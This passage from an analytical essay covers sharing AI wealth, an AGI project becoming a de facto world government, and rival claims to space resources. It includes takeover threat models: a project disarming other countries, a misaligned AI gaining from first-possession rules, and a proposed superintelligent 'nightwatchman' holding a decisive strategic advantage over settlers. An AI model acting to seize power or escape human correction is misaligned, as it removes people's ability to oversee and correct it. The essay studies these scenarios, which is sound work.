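Shares mainly help those who can afford them. A government that wanted 1% of a company worth $1 trillion would have to pay $10 billion. The shares would insure it against a future in which AI companies earned most of the world's income, but it would have paid the market price for them. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Charities, religious organisations and state funds could buy shares on their behalf.

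Forethought's plan would give law-abiding countries the 10% set aside for them, with half divided equally and half according to population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, each would get about $256 million a year plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. That comes to about $32 per person for a country of 10 million people and about $6 per person for India. India's share of the whole project would be below 1%, even though it has more than a sixth of the world's population. A board seat would be harder to get because it would require an investment of over $10 billion if the project raised $1 trillion.

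The Windfall Clause could send far more to poor people, if the distributors chose to. In the earlier example, its $488 billion would be about $60 for each person alive today. None of these plans gives poor countries much power to insist on better terms. People designing a scheme to satisfy states that could start a war have little reason to be generous to other states, except concern for the people who live there.

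### Safety and investors

Giving shareholders more control could make AI more dangerous if they wanted quick profits. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported a warning in June that Wall Street would be able to veto Anthropic's safety mission once the company sold shares. The structure Anthropic filed in October makes such a veto much harder, but it does so by withholding votes that might have reassured foreign governments. Investors can also influence a company without outvoting its founders, because the company may need more of their money. Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

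Bostrom gives several reasons to think that having investors is compatible with safety. Shareholders would have to live in the world that AGI created, so they might care about more than dividends. A public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, has more legal freedom to give up profit. Governments could also forbid unsafe products or place officials inside the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes agreements that already require OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security. This requirement can protect directors who choose to be cautious, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

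Another objection is that open global investment would reward founders and early investors for building something that may endanger everyone. Bostrom answers that they followed the existing rules, so governments should not confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rate did not approach 100%. Critics also object that the plan does little about misuse, misaligned AI or the need for a pause. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules against the first two, but that a pause would need a separate plan.

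More investors could also speed up development, since a company that sells new shares has more money for chips. Foreign governments could avoid much of this effect by buying shares from existing owners. Forethought openly accepts faster development. Its proposed project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead big enough for a pause later. The faster development would be worthwhile only if the project actually paused. The large lead would also alarm countries outside the project.

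### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first AGI quickly designed far more powerful successors, the project that built it could become a de facto world government. Ownership would then matter because the project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If no one stopped the project in time, it could automate most of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other countries and prevent anyone from building a competitor. It might choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to. Forethought does not claim this outcome is certain. It depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much the project needs from outsiders.

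Corporate rules are poorly suited to governing such a body. Shareholders' meetings were not designed to restrain a ruler, and a chief executive with obedient AI could ignore them. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to reach that point, because its government would probably take control first. That may prevent a corporate dictatorship, but foreign shareholders fear such a seizure, and the risk would be greatest just as their shares became most valuable.

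Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a company or a single state. It would set each country's number of votes in advance, so that no country could gain votes by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise more children. It would leave out authoritarian governments, partly because a coalition of democracies would be harder for one leader to capture. But the excluded countries would have the strongest reasons to steal the AI, neglect safety in order to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes giving them large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. It would be hard to convince a country that could soon be powerless that those guarantees would be kept.

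Bostrom proposes open global investment only for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that people will then have better advice about what should replace it. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members kept a similar promise in the 1970s, when the United States still needed their cooperation. Five years after AGI, the United States might need nothing from the other treaty members, who could then insist on new terms only if their off switches and pieces of the key still worked.

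## Claims to resources in space

A treaty that shares out the gains from AI companies would lose most of its value if one member later took nearly everything beyond Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and nearly all the other matter and energy that people might one day use is also beyond it. No country has a recognised claim to any of these resources. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country with a temporary lead in AI could seize the solar system's resources, perhaps without ever attacking anyone, which would give it more than 99.9% of the total.

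### From automated industry to dominance

If machines could do all human work, including building more machines, an economy could turn its output directly into more labour, and large economies might then grow faster than small ones. Suppose economy A is twice the size of economy B and starts out growing at 20% a year, while B starts at 10%. If each growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, A will be six times as large as B after four years and eleven times as large six months later.

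Forethought gives several reasons why one country might not outgrow the rest of the world. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth enough. Countries that trade also grow together, so the leading country or its alliance would need more than half of world output to leave the others behind, and the United States has about a quarter. The reason Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services to foreign factories, so many of the new machines would be abroad, and only a large, coordinated effort could stop rivals from learning how they worked. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, someone replied that secrets would leak less once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them.

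The next step is to move this industry into space, where machines could mine asteroids and build solar collectors to power more machines. A space industry using as much power as humanity does now, roughly 20 trillion watts, would have to double about 44 times to capture the Sun's entire output. Forethought's rough guess is that the number of machines could double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, and perhaps faster later.

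It is unclear whether the first country to expand its industry into space would get nearly all of the solar system's resources. If two countries start together with 60% and 40% of the industry and grow at the same rate, they end up with 60% and 40% of the solar system. But if they start at the same size and one begins five doublings later, the leader ends up with 97%. Even without a head start, expansion could make an existing lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose ground as others copied its technology, but copying would not help them if that country had already taken 90% of the solar system.

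The plan could fail in several ways. Some parts, such as advanced chips, may be hard to make away from Earth, and rivals might be able to cut off the supply. Raw materials could run short before sunlight does. Rivals could also attack while the new industry still consisted of a few launch sites and exposed factories. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, but the omission matters a great deal here, because a country that watches a rival take over the solar system has a reason to attack before its chances get worse, like state A in the earlier two-period example.

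### What the law says

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, "or by any other means". *Star Wars*, by the British think tank Common Wealth, describes disputes over whether the ban covers companies as well as states, and whether it covers extracted material as well as territory. Common Wealth, which wants space to remain a commons, says that until recently most people read the ban as covering all of these. Its argument about companies is good, since private ownership of land normally depends on a state that recognises it. Whether the ban covers extracted material is less clear.

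A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, while denying that this gives the United States a claim to the place itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the sea. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it is much less convincing if a company uses up a whole asteroid or one country's solar collectors leave no sunlight for anyone else.

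The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and the solar system's other bodies the common heritage of mankind. Its members promise to set up an international system for sharing these bodies' resources once mining is about to become practical. Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles, in 2020. The Accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they allow temporary "safety zones" around operations. NASA (2026) counted 76 signatories on 28 September. Stanford's review of emerging technologies notes that Russia and China have not signed. UNDP's *Hope for responsible technological progress* describes the Accords and a Sino-Russian lunar agreement as the centres of two rival blocs. A safety zone around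 the best ice on the Moon could work much like a territorial claim, and countries outside the Accords have not agreed to respect such zones.

None of these agreements has a police force. Any member can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, and an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that year.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The stars beyond the solar system hold far more resources. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models interstellar settlement in which settlers own whatever they reach first. Each colony grows by using the resources of its star, then launches "seeds", small craft that can each start another colony. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, and that colonies have different goals and can act on them. Colonies that stay to build something lasting fall behind. After enough generations, the colonies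 at the frontier are those that use the fastest strategy, whatever the first settlers wanted.

The number of seeds that survive is R/(C × A), where R is the resources a colony has at launch, C is the resources each seed uses and A is the number of seeds launched for each one that survives the journey. Suppose a colony waits until it has a million units, each seed uses 10 and one in 50,000 survives. It launches 100,000 seeds and founds two new colonies. A rival that launches earlier, with half a million units, founds just one, but gets there sooner and takes the star. Hanson proves that at the frontier, competition goes on until on average only one seed from each colony survives, so everything that could have supported a second colony goes into speed.

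Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Resources that take too long to exploit would survive, but few settlers would stay to use them, because those behind the frontier would want to catch up.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, is less worried about waste. If settlers can turn matter into energy perfectly and use half their mass as fuel, the other half can travel at 87% of the speed of light. Using 90% as fuel raises this to 99.5%, and using 99% raises it to 99.995%. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, that last increase saves about five million years. A settler determined to be first might use 99%, although only a hundredth of the original mass would be left as probes, because the original mass is tiny compared with what the probes could claim on arrival. Sandberg's settlers make a few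 very long flights, whereas Hanson's make many short ones and use fuel to accelerate again at every star, so the amount of waste depends heavily on the number of stops. Settlers could also race first and make better use of what they had won later, if they still wanted to.

Sandberg's results about who wins are more worrying. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send the same probes to the same destinations faster and take everything. A group that holds 60% of the solar system might therefore end up with all the stars. The stronger group can wait to launch, because over a billion light years, travelling faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. The weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

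The weaker group can also win if the stronger one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources leaves immediately for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need about 360 years if it also left immediately. But if the rival first spends a little over ten years gathering resources nearby, it can fly faster and arrive after 214 years in all. It would lose the race if it gathered for less than 7 years or more than 40.

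Sandberg concludes that settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact with one another. Hanson (2008) similarly argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### First possession

Forethought thinks the default is quite likely to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes a resource first keeps it. This would mainly benefit the country or company with the best AI and rockets. It could also benefit a misaligned AI, since machines can operate in space more easily than people.

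Owners would have to enforce their claims largely by themselves. The economist Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, thinks they often could. A mining settlement can dig into its asteroid and throw rocks at intruders, whose only protection is their ship. An owner might also spend more on defending a claim than it is worth in order to deter others, as Britain did over the Falkland Islands. This deters people only if they agree about who owns what. Courts can also punish settlers by seizing any property they still have on Earth.

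Friedman suggests that landing on an asteroid might be enough to own it. Under this rule, a single actor could claim a million asteroids by landing a small robot on each. Friedman also warns that people waste resources when they compete to qualify for ownership, as some economists think American homesteaders did by settling land too early. Giving ownership to whoever arrives first makes a short lead more valuable, which gives rivals a stronger reason to attack the leader. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests pushing for an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty makes such seizures illegal.

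### Equal shares and auctions

If all 8.2 billion people had an equal share of the Sun's output, each share would equal about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Poor people would gain the most relative to what they have today. But Americans would get only about 4% of the total, because they are about 4% of the world's population. If the United States could take 60% of the solar system by itself, an equal division would be far outside the bargaining range unless other countries could inflict heavy losses on it in response.

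People might also sell their shares. The AI Futures Project imagines tradable claims to distant galaxies in *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should manage the arrival of superintelligence. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up the claims, much as a few people gained control of Russian industry after ordinary citizens sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. It proposes banning sales, and suggests dividing only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leaving the rest for later. One reader replied that people could copy themselves to collect more shares in later rounds, and the author suggested counting all of a person's copies as one owner. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims.

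Someone would have to keep a register of these claims and protect owners who had no spacecraft. A country with spacecraft could ignore the register or force its citizens to sign over their shares. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it unimaginative to expect human property rights to survive advanced AI.

An auction would give each asteroid or region of space to the highest bidder, as governments do with radio frequencies. In the basic contest model, two equal rivals together spend half of a prize's value fighting over it. An auction turns much of that spending into a payment, which the seller could share among everyone. The rich would still get the resources, and the public would gain only if bidders paid a good price, which is doubtful because the Sun's output could be worth far more than all the bidders own today. To avoid relying on upfront payment, the seller could lease resources for short periods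 or take a percentage of what they produced. A buyer might stop paying once it was too strong to punish, and a losing bidder might take the resource anyway.

### Common ownership

Under common ownership, an international body would license mining and share the income, as the Moon Agreement intended. Countries without space programmes would gain most. Common ownership can discourage people from producing and maintaining things, but Friedman points out that asteroids already exist, so nobody has to produce them. The objection to common ownership is stronger once somebody has spent years turning an asteroid into a habitat.

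The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already coordinates the positions and radio frequencies of satellites that stay above the same point on Earth. Countries cooperate largely because a satellite that causes interference usually suffers from it too. Mining an asteroid without a licence would not harm the miner in this way. The countries most able to ignore the Moon Agreement never joined it, and its members have no means of stopping them. If an international body could stop them, countries would have a strong reason to fight for control of it.

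### Limits that begin when growth accelerates

Forethought also suggests postponing the division. Countries could agree now on limits that take effect only if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, or if the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments that consider these events unlikely give up little by agreeing, and no government yet knows which countries the limits would restrain. Countries that later fell behind would gain most. This addresses the commitment problem better than a promise to share would, because it prevents the shift in power that would tempt the leading country to break its promise.

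The limits would have to work quickly. A space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven years. One that doubled every month would take less than seven months, which would be too short for negotiations. Other countries would have to enforce the limits with penalties on Earth, or with force if the penalties failed. They would probably notice the launches and solar collectors of a country that broke the limits, since large industry is hard to hide.

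A probe to another star would be much harder to stop. Sandberg mentions possible payloads of 30 grams, and nobody could call one back. Forethought therefore suggests that new space laws and treaties forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. It also wants major new agreements to expire unless their members renew them. That would avoid making today's mistakes permanent, but a country that expected to win could prepare for the expiry date and refuse to renew.

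### A monitor on every probe

Even an agreement that was well enforced on Earth would be of little use in another galaxy, because millions of years might pass before anyone else knew that settlers there had conquered their neighbours. Trade between settlers in different galaxies would be just as difficult, because one could keep its side of a deal for two million years before learning that the other had cheated.

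Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published on 26 August, proposes sending the enforcer along with the settlers. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which Forethought names after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and enforces contracts. The AI would do the following:

- It would keep a decisive strategic advantage within the colony, watching large industry and any new AI systems that might challenge it.
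- It would stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others, creating suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe.
- It would allow a new probe to leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing.
- It would enforce contracts with distant settlers if both sides asked it to, and might collect taxes.

Otherwise, settlers would govern themselves. Each side could trust a contract because an enforcer that both had accepted would already be at the other end. The enforcer is a version of the AI delegate that its owner cannot reprogram, but with power over its owner.

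The proposal does little to settle the first conflict, which would take place on Earth. It works only if someone can already stop every probe that has no nightwatchman AI, and Forethought accepts that a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with an early probe. Rival governments would also have to agree on what the nightwatchman should forbid and who could change its instructions. Whoever secretly controlled its design would have power over every colony, so rivals could end up fighting over that control too.

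Each nightwatchman would also have to be extremely reliable. If settlers reached 10 billion stars and the nightwatchman at each star had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, about ten would fail. One failure could harm everyone if it is physically possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate that there is about a 25% chance this is possible. Identical nightwatchmen might all share the same fault. Using many different designs would avoid that, but would make it more likely that at least one design was faulty.

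Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might need to monitor every large factory and check how people used their computers. It says that nobody should trust a present government with such power, and that it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress for billions of years, but if they were too easy to change, someone could rewrite them for a bad purpose. Colonies would eventually be too far apart to receive corrections to the rules.

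Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies out of one another's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, and most of the people who ever lived might live after the surveillance ended. But nothing would prevent the rulers of a galaxy from causing enormous suffering within it.
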